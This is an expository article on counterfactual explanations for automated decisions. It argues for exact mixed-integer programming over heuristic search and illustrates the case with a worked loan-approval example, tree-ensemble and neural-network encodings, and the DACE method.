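# Counterfactual Explanations That Fit the Data: Mixed-Integer Optimisation versus Heuristic Search

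## Counterfactual explanations as an optimisation problem

A counterfactual explanation describes how the input to an automated decision would have to differ for the decision to change. For example, if a bank's model refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 a year, the explanation might be that an income of £45,000 would have secured it. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed counterfactuals as a general way to explain automated decisions. They argued that a counterfactual can help a person understand a decision, contest it, or learn what to change before applying again, and that this requires no account of the model's inner workings.

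Many changes to an applicant's data would reverse a refusal, but most are useless to the applicant, such as raising their income to £10 million. Methods therefore search for the smallest change that works, so the explanation is the solution to an optimisation problem. Researchers broadly agree on the problem but disagree about how to solve it, and in particular about whether a solution needs a proof that no smaller change exists.

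### The problem and a small example

Call the original input the factual, x, and the altered version the counterfactual, x′. A classifier f assigns every input to a class, and y′ is the class the person wants. The problem is then:

minimise cost(x, x′) over all x′
subject to f(x′) = y′ and x′ ∈ A(x)

Here A(x) is the set of inputs the person could reach from x. A counterfactual x′ is valid if it meets the condition on f, actionable if it lies in A(x), and feasible if it satisfies every condition in the problem.

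Suppose a loan applicant has an income of 35 and debts of 20, both measured in whole thousands. The lender's classifier adds the scores of two decision trees. Tree 1 gives 0.2 if income is at most 40 and 0.7 otherwise. Tree 2 gives 0.8 if debt is at most 15 and 0.3 otherwise. The lender approves applicants whose total is at least 1.0. The distance from the applicant to a counterfactual is the absolute change in income divided by 10, plus the absolute change in debt divided by 5.

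| Income | Debt | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Total | Decision | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 20 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | refused | 0 |
| 41 | 20 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.0 | approved | 0.6 |
| 35 | 15 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | approved | 1.0 |
| 41 | 15 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.5 | approved | 1.6 |

The counterfactual that requires the smallest change is an income of 41. Two trees with two outcomes each allow only four combinations, so checking the table is enough to find it. A real ensemble may have hundreds of trees with many outcomes each, which gives too many combinations to list.

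The set A(x) can change the optimal counterfactual. If a contract fixes the applicant's salary, the optimal counterfactual becomes a debt of 15, with an objective value of 1.0. If the debt cannot change either, no counterfactual exists, which means the applicant can do nothing to get this model's approval.

### What a good counterfactual must satisfy

*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) collects desirable properties from earlier work, namely minimality, similarity, plausibility, discriminative power, actionability, causality and fairness, and adds diversity and stability for sets of explanations. Validity, actionability, sparsity and plausibility matter most for the choice between exact and heuristic search.

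Validity depends only on the model. An applicant who raises their income to 41 will get this classifier's approval, whether or not they would repay the loan. Wachter and colleagues emphasised that such a statement holds without any knowledge of what causes what in the world. Validity is either yes or no for each person, so evaluations usually report the share of people for whom a method finds a valid counterfactual, as *Fair Recourse for All* (2026) does.

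*Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) gives the clearest treatment of actionability. It studies what it calls recourse, a person's ability to change a model's decision by changing things within their power. Some features are immutable, such as age if the person has to act today. Others can change in only one direction, since a person can gain a doctorate but not lose one. Many take only whole-number values, so a change from five credit cards to half a card is meaningless. Each of these restrictions is a constraint on x′.

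Whether a counterfactual should be actionable depends on its purpose. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. For Black students, the closest counterfactuals included a change of race. Students cannot act on that, but it is evidence that the prediction depends on race, which a student contesting the decision would want. A search restricted to actionable changes would not have produced this evidence.

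Sparsity means that few features change. An explanation that changes one or two features is easier to follow than one that changes twenty, and both nearby answers in the loan example are sparse.

Plausibility is harder to define, but loosely it means that x′ should look like a case that could occur. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, ask that x′ stay near the region the data occupy or satisfy structural rules. *Fair Recourse for All* measures plausibility by the error that a neural network trained to reconstruct realistic inputs makes on x′. Karimi, Barthe and colleagues (2019), in *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions*, use the word to mean respecting data types and leaving features such as sex and race unchanged, much of which other authors would call actionability. Two papers can therefore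 both report plausible counterfactuals but have measured different things. *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025) adds that very few methods prioritise plausibility. In the loan example, the cost does not reflect whether people with an income of 41 and a debt of 20 are common or unheard of.

### Measuring the cost

The cost function decides which counterfactual counts as closest, and a poor choice can give absurd answers. In the law school experiment, Wachter and colleagues first used the squared distance, which is the sum of the squared changes. Race took only the values 0 and 1 in the data, but the search returned values such as 0.3 and −1.0. When they forced race to be 0 or 1, the search mostly changed earlier grades, because grades have a much narrower range than exam scores and changing them adds little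 to the distance. Two students' counterfactuals had grade-point averages of −1.6 and 8.4.

Their remedy was to add up absolute changes, a measure known as the L1 norm, and to divide each one by how much the feature typically varies:

cost(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, meaning the median distance of the data points from that feature's median. Changing a feature by a given amount therefore adds less to the cost if the feature varies widely, and a few extreme values barely affect the MAD. The loan example uses this cost, with a MAD of 10 for income and 5 for debt. With the same cost, the counterfactuals for all five students that Wachter and colleagues tabulated kept earlier grades fixed and changed only exam score and race.

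The L1 norm also favours sparse counterfactuals, because splitting a change across several features does not reduce the L1 distance. Splitting does reduce the squared distance, which therefore favours small changes to every feature. *ACE* (2025), which describes a sampling-based method, adds an L1 penalty to encourage sparsity. The penalty does not set a firm limit on the number of changed features, though. A method that needs such a limit has to count the changed features, which requires binary variables.

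A binary feature has a MAD of zero unless its two values are equally common, because the median is the more common value and most distances from it are zero. Dividing by a MAD of zero is impossible, so *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* (Russell, 2019) replaces the MAD with a rescaled standard deviation for such features.

Ustun and colleagues measured cost in percentiles of the population instead. Their maximum percentile shift is the largest percentile change a person must make in any one feature. If the lowest possible cost is 0.25, every action that reverses the decision moves some feature by at least 25 percentiles. A second version assigns a higher cost to changes that start from a high percentile, on the view that climbing from the 90th to the 95th percentile of income is harder than climbing from the 50th to the 55th. Unless an expert supplies better weights, both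 versions assume that a percentile is equally hard to gain in every feature. The MAD cost makes the same unstated assumption about its own units.

### Mixed-integer programmes and branch and bound

A linear programme minimises a weighted sum of variables subject to linear inequalities. A mixed-integer linear programme, or MILP, also restricts some variables to integers. *Machine Learning Augmented Branch and Bound for Mixed Integer Linear Programming* (Scavuzzo, Lodi and colleagues, 2024) writes a MILP as minimising cᵀx subject to Ax ≥ b, where some entries of x must be integers, some must be 0 or 1, and the rest may be any non-negative number.

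A standard reformulation puts the L1 cost in this form. The new income becomes 35 + rise − fall, where rise and fall are at least zero, and the cost becomes (rise + fall)/10. Because the solver minimises the cost, it never makes both positive, so their sum equals the absolute change in income.

The classifier can also be expressed with linear constraints, using binary variables. In the loan example, let a = 1 if income exceeds Tree 1's threshold, and b = 1 if debt is low enough for Tree 2's better score. The total score is then 0.5 + 0.5a + 0.5b, so approval requires a + b ≥ 1. Further linear constraints, described in the next section, link a and b to the actual income and debt.

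Whole-number requirements make such problems hard. *Operational Research* (2023) classes mixed-integer programming as NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every instance in time that grows only polynomially with its size. Vitercik (2024), in *Integer programming solvers*, calculates that a computer trying every combination, at a billion a second, would take one second for 30 binary variables, 11.6 days for 50 and 31 years for 60.

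Mixed-integer solvers use branch and bound, a method that Ailsa Land and Alison Doig published in 1960. It starts by dropping the whole-number requirements, which leaves an ordinary linear programme, called the relaxation, that is much easier to solve. Because the relaxation has fewer restrictions than the original problem, its minimum can never be higher than the original's, so it gives a lower bound.

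If the relaxed answer is whole wherever it should be, the search is over. Usually, some variable comes out fractional. Gurobi's *Mixed Integer Programming Basics*, a primer from the company behind a widely used solver, gives the example of a variable that should be whole but comes out at 5.7. The solver then splits the problem into two copies, one requiring the variable to be at most 5 and the other at least 6. This excludes the fractional answer but no whole-number ones. The split is called branching, and repeating it produces a tree of subproblems.

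Whenever a subproblem yields a whole-number solution with a lower objective value than any before it, the solver stores that solution as the incumbent. It can discard a subproblem without further branching if its relaxation has no feasible solution, or if the relaxation's optimal value is at least as high as the incumbent's. In Vitercik's four-variable example, solving five relaxations is enough for a problem whose full tree has 31 nodes.

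Throughout the search, the solver keeps an upper and a lower limit on the minimum objective value. The upper limit is the incumbent's objective value, and the lower limit is the smallest relaxed objective value among the unfinished subproblems. The difference between them is the optimality gap. When the gap reaches zero, the incumbent is provably optimal.

In the loan example, suppose the constraints that tie a and b to the applicant's figures are loose enough for both switches to equal 0.5 while income and debt stay unchanged. The relaxation then sets a = b = 0.5 and satisfies a + b ≥ 1 at a cost of 0, which gives a valid but uninformative lower bound of 0. The solver branches on a. With a = 0, approval requires b = 1, so debt must fall to 15, which gives the first incumbent at a cost of 1.0. The lower bound remains 0 because the branch with a = 1 is unexplored. That branch gives an income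 of 41 at a cost of 0.6, which becomes the new incumbent. No branches remain, so the lower bound rises to 0.6, proving that the incumbent is optimal.

If the solver stopped after exploring only a = 0, it would return a debt of 15, which is a valid answer but has an objective value 0.4 above the optimum. If it explored the other branch first, it would find the optimal income of 41 at once, but stopping there would leave optimality unproven because the branch with a = 0 would still have a lower bound of 0. In both cases the solver would report an incumbent and a gap, so its output would not show whether the incumbent was optimal. On large problems, the incumbent often stops improving early, and the solver spends the remaining hours raising the lower bound.

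If the solver stops early with an incumbent of 1.0 and a lower bound of 0.8, the incumbent is at most 0.2 above the optimum. Solvers usually report this gap as a fraction. Scavuzzo and colleagues follow the convention of dividing by the smaller of the two numbers, which gives a gap of 25% here. If the solver rules out every branch without finding an incumbent, no counterfactual exists. If it runs out of time without finding one, a counterfactual may or may not exist.

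A heuristic returns a good answer without a lower bound. Exact solvers also use heuristics to look for a good solution quickly, and these may fail. The difference is therefore that an exact method also provides a lower bound and guarantees that, with enough time, the gap between that bound and the best solution found will close.

The time a solver needs depends less on problem size than a newcomer would expect. Justin, Sun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mixed-Integer Optimization for Responsible Machine Learning* that the strength of the relaxation often predicts difficulty better than the number of variables or constraints. The loan example shows this on a small scale. If the constraints instead require income to be at least 35 + 6a and debt to be at most 20 − 5b, setting a switch to one half requires half the corresponding change. The first relaxation then gives a = 1, b = 0 and a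 cost of 0.6, and the search ends without branching. Solvers have also become much faster, and Vidal and Ferry cite speed-ups of three to six orders of magnitude since the early 2000s from better algorithms and hardware combined.

### Where the methods came from

Researchers applied optimisation to this problem before it was called "counterfactual". In *Optimal action extraction for random forests and boosted trees*, Cui, Chen and colleagues (2015) sought the plan with the lowest total penalty for moving an input to a desired class when the classifier is a tree ensemble, a model that adds up the outputs of many decision trees. They proved the problem NP-hard and wrote it as an integer linear programme for existing solvers.

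Wachter and colleagues took another route two years later. They folded the validity condition into the quantity to be minimised:

λ (f(x′) − y′)² + cost(x, x′)

Here f gives a score rather than a class, y′ is the target score, and λ sets how much a miss on the target matters. They started from random values of x′, minimised this expression with a standard gradient-based optimiser for training neural networks, and raised λ until the score came close enough to the target. Such a search can settle in a local minimum, a point that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall, so they ran it from several starting points and kept the best result.

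Russell, a co-author of that paper, soon set out its weaknesses. The counterfactual meets the target closely only if λ is large, but a large λ turns the expression into a deep, narrow valley along the classifier's decision boundary, where numerical search is unstable. Russell kept validity as an explicit constraint and passed the problem to an integer programming solver. He was concerned with credit data in which a single variable mixes ordinary numbers with special codes. For instance, "Months since most recent delinquency" may hold a count of months or a code for "no bureau record". His constraints guarantee that every counterfactual translates back into a legitimate record.

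Ustun and colleagues presented their integer programme at the same conference in January 2019. Both papers deal with linear classifiers, which compare a weighted sum of features with a threshold. On credit-scoring problems, the solver took under a tenth of a second to find a provably lowest-cost action or prove that none existed, which was fast enough to audit whole populations. They trained a series of models on a dataset of 30,000 credit card holders, with increasing pressure to use few features. Accuracy hardly changed, but the median cost of recourse rose from 0.20 to 0.39, and a growing number of people had no recourse at all. The cause was a feature that recorded whether someone had ever defaulted, since a past default cannot be undone. Such an audit requires proof, because a search can fail to find an action that exists.

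Karimi and colleagues obtained guarantees differently, by translating the classifier and the distance into logical formulae. They had a solver check whether any counterfactual lay within a given distance, then narrowed that distance by binary search. This method finds a counterfactual as close to optimal as the user specifies and gives a distance below which none exists.

Researchers have since taken three positions on the problem. Supporters of exact methods hold that an explanation presented as the smallest change should come with a proof, which a solver can supply while enforcing every constraint exactly. Supporters of evolutionary and other black-box search prefer to propose candidates, score them and improve the best, because this needs only the classifier's outputs and works with any cost function or plausibility score, linear or not. Supporters of gradient and generative methods follow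 the classifier's gradient, or train a model of the data that produces counterfactuals directly, and give up proof for speed on large neural networks and high-dimensional inputs.

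## The case for exact solvers: writing a classifier as linear constraints

In *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles*, Parmentier and Vidal (2021) argue for exact solvers by raising three objections to heuristic search. A heuristic can miss the most natural explanation, it can give the same person different explanations depending on where the search starts, and a small change to the rules can force researchers to redesign the algorithm. Parmentier and Vidal propose writing the classifier, the person's options and every other requirement as linear constraints, and leaving the search to a general-purpose solver.

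Any counterfactual the solver returns satisfies every constraint, even if it stops early. Given enough time, the solver also proves that no other counterfactual is better under the chosen objective, or that no counterfactual satisfies the constraints. A new requirement adds a few lines to the programme without changing the solver. Vidal and Ferry add that constraints make the requirements explicit, so other people can check them.

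Parmentier and Vidal also argue that an optimal counterfactual depends only on its mathematical definition, not on the search that found it. This holds for the minimum objective value, but two counterfactuals can share that value, and the solver may return either.

The case for exact solvers depends on linear constraints that reproduce the classifier's decisions exactly. Such constraints exist for linear models, tree ensembles and a common kind of neural network.

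### Writing down what can change

The simplest encoding is a menu. For each feature k, the modeller lists the changes the person could make, including no change, and gives each one a binary variable πₖᵢ that equals 1 if the counterfactual uses change i. If aₖᵢ is the size of that change, two constraints are enough:

Σᵢ πₖᵢ = 1
x′ₖ = xₖ + Σᵢ aₖᵢ πₖᵢ

The first constraint makes the solver pick exactly one entry, and the second calculates the new value. The cost is Σₖ Σᵢ cₖᵢ πₖᵢ. Because the modeller calculates each cₖᵢ before the solver starts, the cost of a change can follow any formula, including the percentile costs of Ustun and colleagues, which are not linear in the feature. The menu can also enforce actionability. *Ordered Counterfactual Explanation by Mixed-Integer Linear Optimization* (Kanamori, Takagi and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of age, which must be a positive whole number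 and cannot fall, so its menu contains no decreases.

For a tree ensemble, the menu for income needs far fewer entries than there are possible incomes, because the decision can change only where income crosses one of the trees' thresholds. If the objective adds up the changes feature by feature, the menu needs only the value closest to the factual income in each interval between thresholds.

Categorical features need one more constraint. Data scientists usually replace a feature such as housing with a separate 0–1 variable for each category (rents, owns, lives with family), called a one-hot encoding. A search that treats these variables as independent can return an applicant who both rents and owns. Requiring the variables to add up to 1 prevents this.

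Some features are partly numerical and partly categorical, like the credit variable in Russell's work that holds either a number of months or a special code. Russell described the legitimate values of such a feature with a set of constraints called the mixed polytope, a polytope being a region with flat sides. Němeček, Pevný and Mareček (2024), in *Generating Likely Counterfactuals Using Sum-Product Networks*, restate it in a form that is easy to follow. Take an applicant whose most recent missed payment was 7 months ago, and suppose that the count can run from 0 to 80 and that there are three codes. Let d₁, d₂ and d₃ be binary variables for the codes and d₀ a binary variable for "this is a real number of months". The constraints are:

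d₀ + d₁ + d₂ + d₃ = 1
c = 7d₀ − l + u
0 ≤ l ≤ 7d₀
0 ≤ u ≤ 73d₀

If d₀ = 1, the count c can take any value from 0 to 80, and l and u measure how far it has fallen or risen, which the cost function uses. If one of the codes is 1 instead, l, u and c must all be 0, so no solution can combine 12 months with "no bureau record". For an applicant whose record holds a code, Russell replaces the 7 with the median number of months, so that a change from the code to a real number is measured from a typical value.

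Taken alone, these constraints define a region whose corners are all legitimate values, so a linear programme over it gives a legitimate answer without any whole-number requirement. Russell points out that this no longer holds once the programme also contains the classifier, because the classifier's constraint cuts through the region and creates new corners with fractional values. The solver therefore still has to enforce whole numbers.

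A limit on the number of changed features needs a binary variable zₖ for each feature. Maragno, Röber and Birbil (2022), in *Counterfactual Explanations Using Optimization With Constraint Learning*, write it as:

|x′ₖ − xₖ| ≤ M zₖ for every feature k
Σₖ zₖ ≤ K

M is a number larger than any possible change. If zₖ = 0, feature k cannot change. If zₖ = 1, the first constraint allows any change. This is called a big-M constraint, and it is also used to encode neural networks.

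### Linear classifiers and tree ensembles

A linear classifier approves an applicant if a weighted sum of features reaches a threshold, a condition that is a linear constraint. Logistic regression works the same way, because its predicted probability rises with the weighted sum, so a threshold on the probability is equivalent to a threshold on the sum.

For other models, Kanamori and colleagues use a common form in which the classifier compares a weighted sum of several small functions' outputs with a threshold. These functions may be single features, decision trees or the units of a neural network. The comparison is linear, so only the functions need encoding.

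A decision tree sends each input to one of its leaves, and each leaf holds a score. Cui and colleagues gave every leaf a binary variable, φₜₗ for leaf l of tree t, which equals 1 if the counterfactual lands there. The constraints must then make sure that the leaves chosen in different trees agree with one another, since a counterfactual cannot have an income above 40 in one tree and below 30 in the next. Kanamori, Takagi and colleagues (2020), in *DACE*, connect the leaves to the menu of changes:

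Σₗ φₜₗ = 1 for every tree t
D φₜₗ ≤ Σₖ Σᵢ πₖᵢ, where i runs over the changes to feature k that are compatible with leaf l

D is the number of features. Each feature uses exactly one entry from its menu, so the right-hand side counts the features whose values the leaf accepts. φₜₗ can equal 1 only if this count is D, meaning that the leaf accepts the value of every feature.

The loan example can be written out in full as a programme of this kind. Each feature needs only two candidate values, because each tree has a single threshold. Let a₀ and a₁ stand for incomes of 35 and 41, and b₀ and b₁ for debts of 20 and 15. Let u₀ and u₁ be the leaves of Tree 1, with scores 0.2 and 0.7, and v₀ and v₁ the leaves of Tree 2, with scores 0.3 and 0.8.

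minimise 0.6a₁ + 1.0b₁
subject to
a₀ + a₁ = 1 and b₀ + b₁ = 1 (one value per feature)
u₀ + u₁ = 1 and v₀ + v₁ = 1 (one leaf per tree)
2u₀ ≤ a₀ + b₀ + b₁ and 2u₁ ≤ a₁ + b₀ + b₁ (Tree 1 agrees with the income)
2v₀ ≤ b₀ + a₀ + a₁ and 2v₁ ≤ b₁ + a₀ + a₁ (Tree 2 agrees with the debt)
0.2u₀ + 0.7u₁ + 0.3v₀ + 0.8v₁ ≥ 1.0 (the lender approves)
all variables are 0 or 1

We can solve it by hand by substituting u₀ = 1 − u₁ and v₀ = 1 − v₁ in the approval constraint, which becomes u₁ + v₁ ≥ 1, so at least one tree must give its better score. Since b₀ + b₁ = 1, the constraint on u₁ becomes 2u₁ ≤ a₁ + 1, so u₁ = 1 requires a₁ = 1. Similarly, v₁ = 1 requires b₁ = 1. The applicant must therefore raise their income at a cost of 0.6 or reduce their debt at a cost of 1.0. Raising their income to 41 has the lower cost.

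The relaxation of this programme is loose. Without the whole-number requirement, 2u₁ ≤ a₁ + 1 allows u₁ = 0.5 even if a₁ = 0, because the leaf ignores debt and the constraint always counts that condition as met. The same holds for v₁. Two half-chosen leaves then add up to an approval with an objective value of 0. This looseness forced the solver to branch in the previous section.

The cure is to demand agreement from each feature separately, with u₁ ≤ a₁ and v₁ ≤ b₁. The lower bound then follows in one line:

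0.6a₁ + 1.0b₁ ≥ 0.6(a₁ + b₁) ≥ 0.6(u₁ + v₁) ≥ 0.6

No counterfactual can have a cost below 0.6, and an income of 41 has a cost of exactly 0.6. Together, these facts are a small proof of optimality that anyone can check without repeating the search.

### Trees as flows

The leaf encoding needs a binary variable for every leaf and every menu entry, which becomes a large number in a big forest. Parmentier and Vidal replaced it with a flow in a formulation called OCEAN. One unit enters each tree at the root and travels down to the leaves. Each node v has a continuous variable s(v) between 0 and 1 for the amount that passes through it:

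s(root) = 1
s(v) = s(left child of v) + s(right child of v)

Each depth h of the tree has one binary variable βₕ, which decides whether the unit turns left or right there:

total flow into left children at depth h ≤ βₕ
total flow into right children at depth h ≤ 1 − βₕ

If β is 1 at the root, no flow can go right, so the whole unit goes left. The binary at each later depth also sends the whole unit one way, so it reaches a single leaf. The flow variables therefore equal 0 or 1 without being constrained to be integers. A tree of depth 5 has up to 32 leaves but needs only five of these binaries. A forest of 100 such trees needs 500, compared with up to 3,200 if every leaf had its own.

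The programme must still link the paths to actual feature values. Parmentier and Vidal cut each numerical feature into intervals at the trees' thresholds, add a cut at the factual's own value, and give each interval a variable between 0 and 1 for how much of it the counterfactual's value covers. Suppose income can run from 0 to 100. With cuts at 35 and 40:

income = 35μ₀ + 5μ₁ + 60μ₂, with μ₀ ≥ μ₁ ≥ μ₂

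If the flow goes left at the threshold of 40, μ₂ must be 0, so income cannot exceed 40. If it goes right, μ₁ must be 1 and μ₂ must be at least a small constant ε. With ε = 1/60, the lowest income allowed above the threshold is 41.

This encoding has a tight relaxation. If half a unit goes right, μ₁ must be at least 0.5 and μ₂ at least 1/120, which puts income at 38 and the cost at 0.3, exactly half the cost of the full change. The relaxation of the loan example then gives 0.6 at once. This works only if the programme computes the cost from the μ variables. If it computed the cost from income itself, the relaxation could lower μ₀ slightly, returning income to 35 and approving the applicant at zero cost.

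Parmentier and Vidal prove that their relaxation is never weaker than that of Cui and colleagues. Their programme, OCEAN, is also much smaller, and smaller programmes usually solve faster. For a forest of 100 trees of depth 5 on the Adult dataset of US census records, the older formulation had 163,605 non-zero coefficients and OCEAN had 18,330. At depth 8 the counts were 3,223,586 and 127,755.

### Neural networks

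Most units in a typical neural network compute a weighted sum z of their inputs and then output y = max(0, z). Researchers call this a ReLU, or rectified linear unit. The maximum is not linear, but one binary variable δ and four inequalities reproduce it exactly, provided that z always lies between known bounds L and U, with L negative and U positive:

y ≥ z
y ≥ 0
y ≤ z − L(1 − δ)
y ≤ Uδ

If δ = 1, the first and third inequalities force y = z, and the second then requires z ≥ 0. If δ = 0, the second and fourth force y = 0, and the first then requires z ≤ 0. These are big-M constraints in which the bounds serve as M.

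The bounds strongly affect the relaxation. Suppose z = 0, so that the true output is 0. With L = −4 and U = 6, the relaxation allows any output up to 2.4. With L = −40 and U = 60, it allows up to 24. Loose bounds therefore allow outputs that the network would never produce, and the solver must branch to rule them out.

*Scaling Guarantees for Nearest Counterfactual Explanations* (Mohammadi, Karimi and colleagues, 2020) describes two ways to find bounds. One is interval arithmetic, which takes the worst case for every input. If z = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 1 and both inputs lie between 0 and 1, then L = −2 and U = 3. The bounds soon become too pessimistic when this method is applied layer by layer, because the calculation lets all inputs reach their worst cases together, even when they can't. If two units both copy the same input and a third subtracts one from the other, the answer is always 0, but interval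 arithmetic gives a range from −1 to 1.

The other way replaces every ReLU with a linear approximation that contains it, then minimises and maximises each unit's z under those constraints. This requires solving two extra optimisation problems per unit but gives tighter bounds. Mohammadi and colleagues tighten them further by searching near the factual first, because a small range of inputs gives tight bounds throughout the network. They look for a counterfactual within a very small distance, widen the range rapidly until they find one, and then use binary search to find the nearest.

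### Rules about people

Most rules about what a person can do can each be written in one line. A feature that cannot change gets the constraint x′ₖ = xₖ, and a feature that can only rise gets x′ₖ ≥ xₖ. For an ordered category such as education level, the modeller sets the variables for all levels below the person's current one to 0. Parmentier and Vidal also list logical implications. If feature 1 being true implies that feature 2 is true, the constraint is x₂ ≥ x₁.

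Implications matter because people cannot change their features one at a time. Suppose the lender in the loan example adds a third tree, which gives 0.5 to applicants with a degree and nothing to others. This applicant has no degree. Let a = 1 if income rises to 41, b = 1 if debt falls to 15 and e = 1 if the applicant earns a degree, at a cost of 0.4. Let g be the number of years by which the applicant's age rises, at a cost of 0.1 a year. With the tight version of the tree constraints, the programme shrinks to:

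minimise 0.6a + 1.0b + 0.4e + 0.1g
subject to
a + b + e ≥ 1
g ≥ 0
a, b and e are 0 or 1, and g is a whole number

The optimal counterfactual is a degree at a cost of 0.4, with no change in age. This is impossible, because nobody earns a degree without getting older. If a degree takes at least three years, the missing constraint is g ≥ 3e. Adding it raises the cost of the degree to 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7, so the optimum is again an income of 41, at a cost of 0.6.

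If the applicant's contract fixes their salary, the constraint a = 0 makes the degree optimal, with an objective value of 0.7. If they need the loan today, their age cannot change, so g = 0. The implication then forces e = 0 without a separate constraint on education, and the optimum becomes a debt of 15, with an objective value of 1.0. The same algorithm solves all of these cases.

The cost of ageing is debatable, though, because the applicant will be three years older in three years whatever they do. If the modeller sets the cost of ageing to zero, the cost of the degree returns to 0.4, and the degree becomes optimal even with the implication in place. The solver can prove that an answer is optimal under either cost, but it cannot determine which cost is right.

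The constraints can also specify how large a causal effect is. Maragno and colleagues set a feature's new value to its old value plus the change its causes produce. If the formula for that change is unknown, they train a model to predict the change and include the model in the programme, as they did for the effect of a loan's duration on the amount borrowed.

Kanamori and colleagues also let the solver choose the order of the changes. In their synthetic loan data, working an extra hour a day raises income by 4 and lowers a health score by 0.5. One counterfactual requires an extra hour, a rise of 4 in income and a rise of 3 in health. The extra hour alone produces the rise in income. If the applicant adds the hour first, they must then improve their health by 3.5 points to make up the loss, but if they improve their health first, 3 points are enough. This result assumes that later changes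 leave earlier ones intact, which is doubtful here because longer hours would presumably affect the applicant's health whenever they began.

A solver can also handle diversity with extra constraints. To find a second counterfactual, Russell forbids changes that the first one used and solves again. If a new prohibition leaves no solution, he removes it, and he stops when the solver repeats an earlier answer. In the original loan example, forbidding a higher income gives a debt of 15. Maragno and colleagues instead keep the incumbents that the solver finds along the way. This takes no extra time, but the incumbents are not guaranteed to differ in useful ways.

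Němeček and colleagues tested the practical benefit of "feasible by construction" by explaining the decisions of small neural networks for up to 500 people in each of three datasets. On the German Credit data, DiCE, a method that searches for a diverse set of counterfactuals, found a valid one for 99.2% of people but an actionable one for only 3.4%. The mixed-integer programme found one that was both valid and actionable for 99.4%. On Adult, DiCE found a valid counterfactual for 99.8% of people and an actionable one for 65.4%, while the programme reached 100% on both measures. The comparison probably favours the solver, because Němeček and colleagues describe DiCE as relying on diversity, without data-specific constraints, to produce actionable counterfactuals. Much of the gap may come from leaving the rules out of the search, and a heuristic's designer could add them.

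### Proving that no counterfactual exists

In that experiment, the programme found no counterfactual for 0.6% of the people in German Credit. Němeček and colleagues attribute this to a few cases where no actionable counterfactual existed for the network.

The extended loan example shows how a solver can prove this. Suppose the applicant's salary, debt and age are fixed, so a = 0, b = 0 and g = 0. The implication g ≥ 3e then gives e = 0, and the approval constraint a + b + e ≥ 1 becomes 0 ≥ 1. This contradiction is a certificate of infeasibility. It rules out every possible counterfactual because it follows from the constraints, not from a list of failed attempts. In a larger problem, the solver may have to branch and find a contradiction in every branch.

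The certificate also shows which restrictions together rule out every counterfactual. Dropping any one of the three gives this applicant a counterfactual again, so an adviser could tell them to renegotiate their salary, pay off some debt or wait. Maragno and colleagues recommend adding constraints one at a time, so that the modeller can see which one removes the last solution.

A programme can be infeasible because the menu has too few entries, a bound on income is wrong or a rule about realism is too strict, rather than because of the classifier. The infeasibility certificate shows that the constraints conflict, but a person still has to check that they describe the applicant correctly.

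### Where the guarantee stops

An exact solver needs white-box access to the classifier, meaning every weight, or every threshold and leaf score. A person can read the resulting explanation without knowing the model. The lender has these parameters, but an applicant or an outside auditor usually does not. An auditor could train an imitation of the lender's model and run the solver on that, but the proof would hold only for the imitation. Similarly, a network with smoothly curved units has no exact linear encoding. Mohammadi and colleagues note that their method extends to units that piecewise-linear functions can approximate, but the guarantee then applies to the approximation.

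A solver can also report a counterfactual as valid when the deployed model would not assign it the desired class. In a classifier with several classes, the desired class must score strictly higher than the others, but a mixed-integer linear programme cannot express a strict inequality. Solvers also tolerate small violations. By default, Gurobi accepts a constraint that is off by up to 0.000001 and treats a value within 0.00001 of a whole number as whole. In a big-M constraint with M = 100,000, a binary variable at 0.00001 leaves room for an error of 1.

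Němeček and colleagues deal with the boundary by requiring the network's output to pass its threshold by a margin τ. This margin can exclude valid counterfactuals. In the original loan example, the only possible totals are 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, and the lender approves at 1.0. Any margin above zero rules out both single changes, so the optimal counterfactual changes income and debt together, raising the objective value from 0.6 to 1.6. For an ensemble this small, it is better to set the solver's threshold at 0.75, between the failing total of 0.5 and the passing total of 1.0. Whatever the margin, running the original classifier on the returned counterfactual is a quick check that it is valid.

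The guarantee also covers only the constraints that someone wrote down. Maragno and colleagues showed this on the German Credit data by adding constraints in stages. With only validity, closeness and coherent categories, the optimal counterfactual had a negative credit amount. After they added sparsity and actionability, one counterfactual changed only the applicant's age, which satisfied every constraint but was unlikely to describe a realistic person given the other features. The results became more sensible only after Maragno and colleagues also required the counterfactual to lie close to real applicants, which led to more and larger changes.

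An exact solver may also run out of time before it finds a counterfactual. Němeček and colleagues allowed two minutes per person. When they required each counterfactual to be at least as likely as the median training example, according to a model of the data, the solver found one for 90.6% of people on Adult and only 60% on Give Me Some Credit, a dataset of borrowers. Without that requirement, it found one for everybody in both datasets. They attribute the shortfall to the time limit, though some of those people may have had no counterfactual that was likely enough. *FOCUS* (2019), which describes a gradient-based method for tree ensembles, reports a similar problem with DACE. In every setting tested, DACE produced counterfactuals for only part of the test set, and the size of the tree model limited the settings in which it could run at all.

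## DACE: putting the data distribution into the cost

Maragno and colleagues got sensible counterfactuals only after they required each one to lie close to real applicants. Two years earlier, Kanamori and colleagues had built a related requirement into the cost with DACE (distribution-aware counterfactual explanation). DACE raises the cost when a change goes against the way features usually vary together, and when the counterfactual is more isolated than real cases are.

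Kanamori's (2022) doctoral thesis, *Studies on Explainable Machine Learning Based on Integer Linear Optimization*, develops the method further and illustrates the problem with data on home equity lines of credit (loans secured on a house) from the credit-scoring company FICO. For one refused applicant, the percentile cost of Ustun and colleagues led to a counterfactual that changed only the age of the oldest account, from 30 months to 126. The average length of the applicant's credit history stayed at 20 months, although the two figures usually rise together. For another, the same cost led to a counterfactual that raised an external risk score from 65 to 77 while 90% of the applicant's accounts remained instalment loans, a combination that no one in the training data had.

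DACE changed a second feature in each case. The first counterfactual had an oldest account of 109 months and an average of 46 months. The second had a risk score of 76 and an instalment share of 58%.

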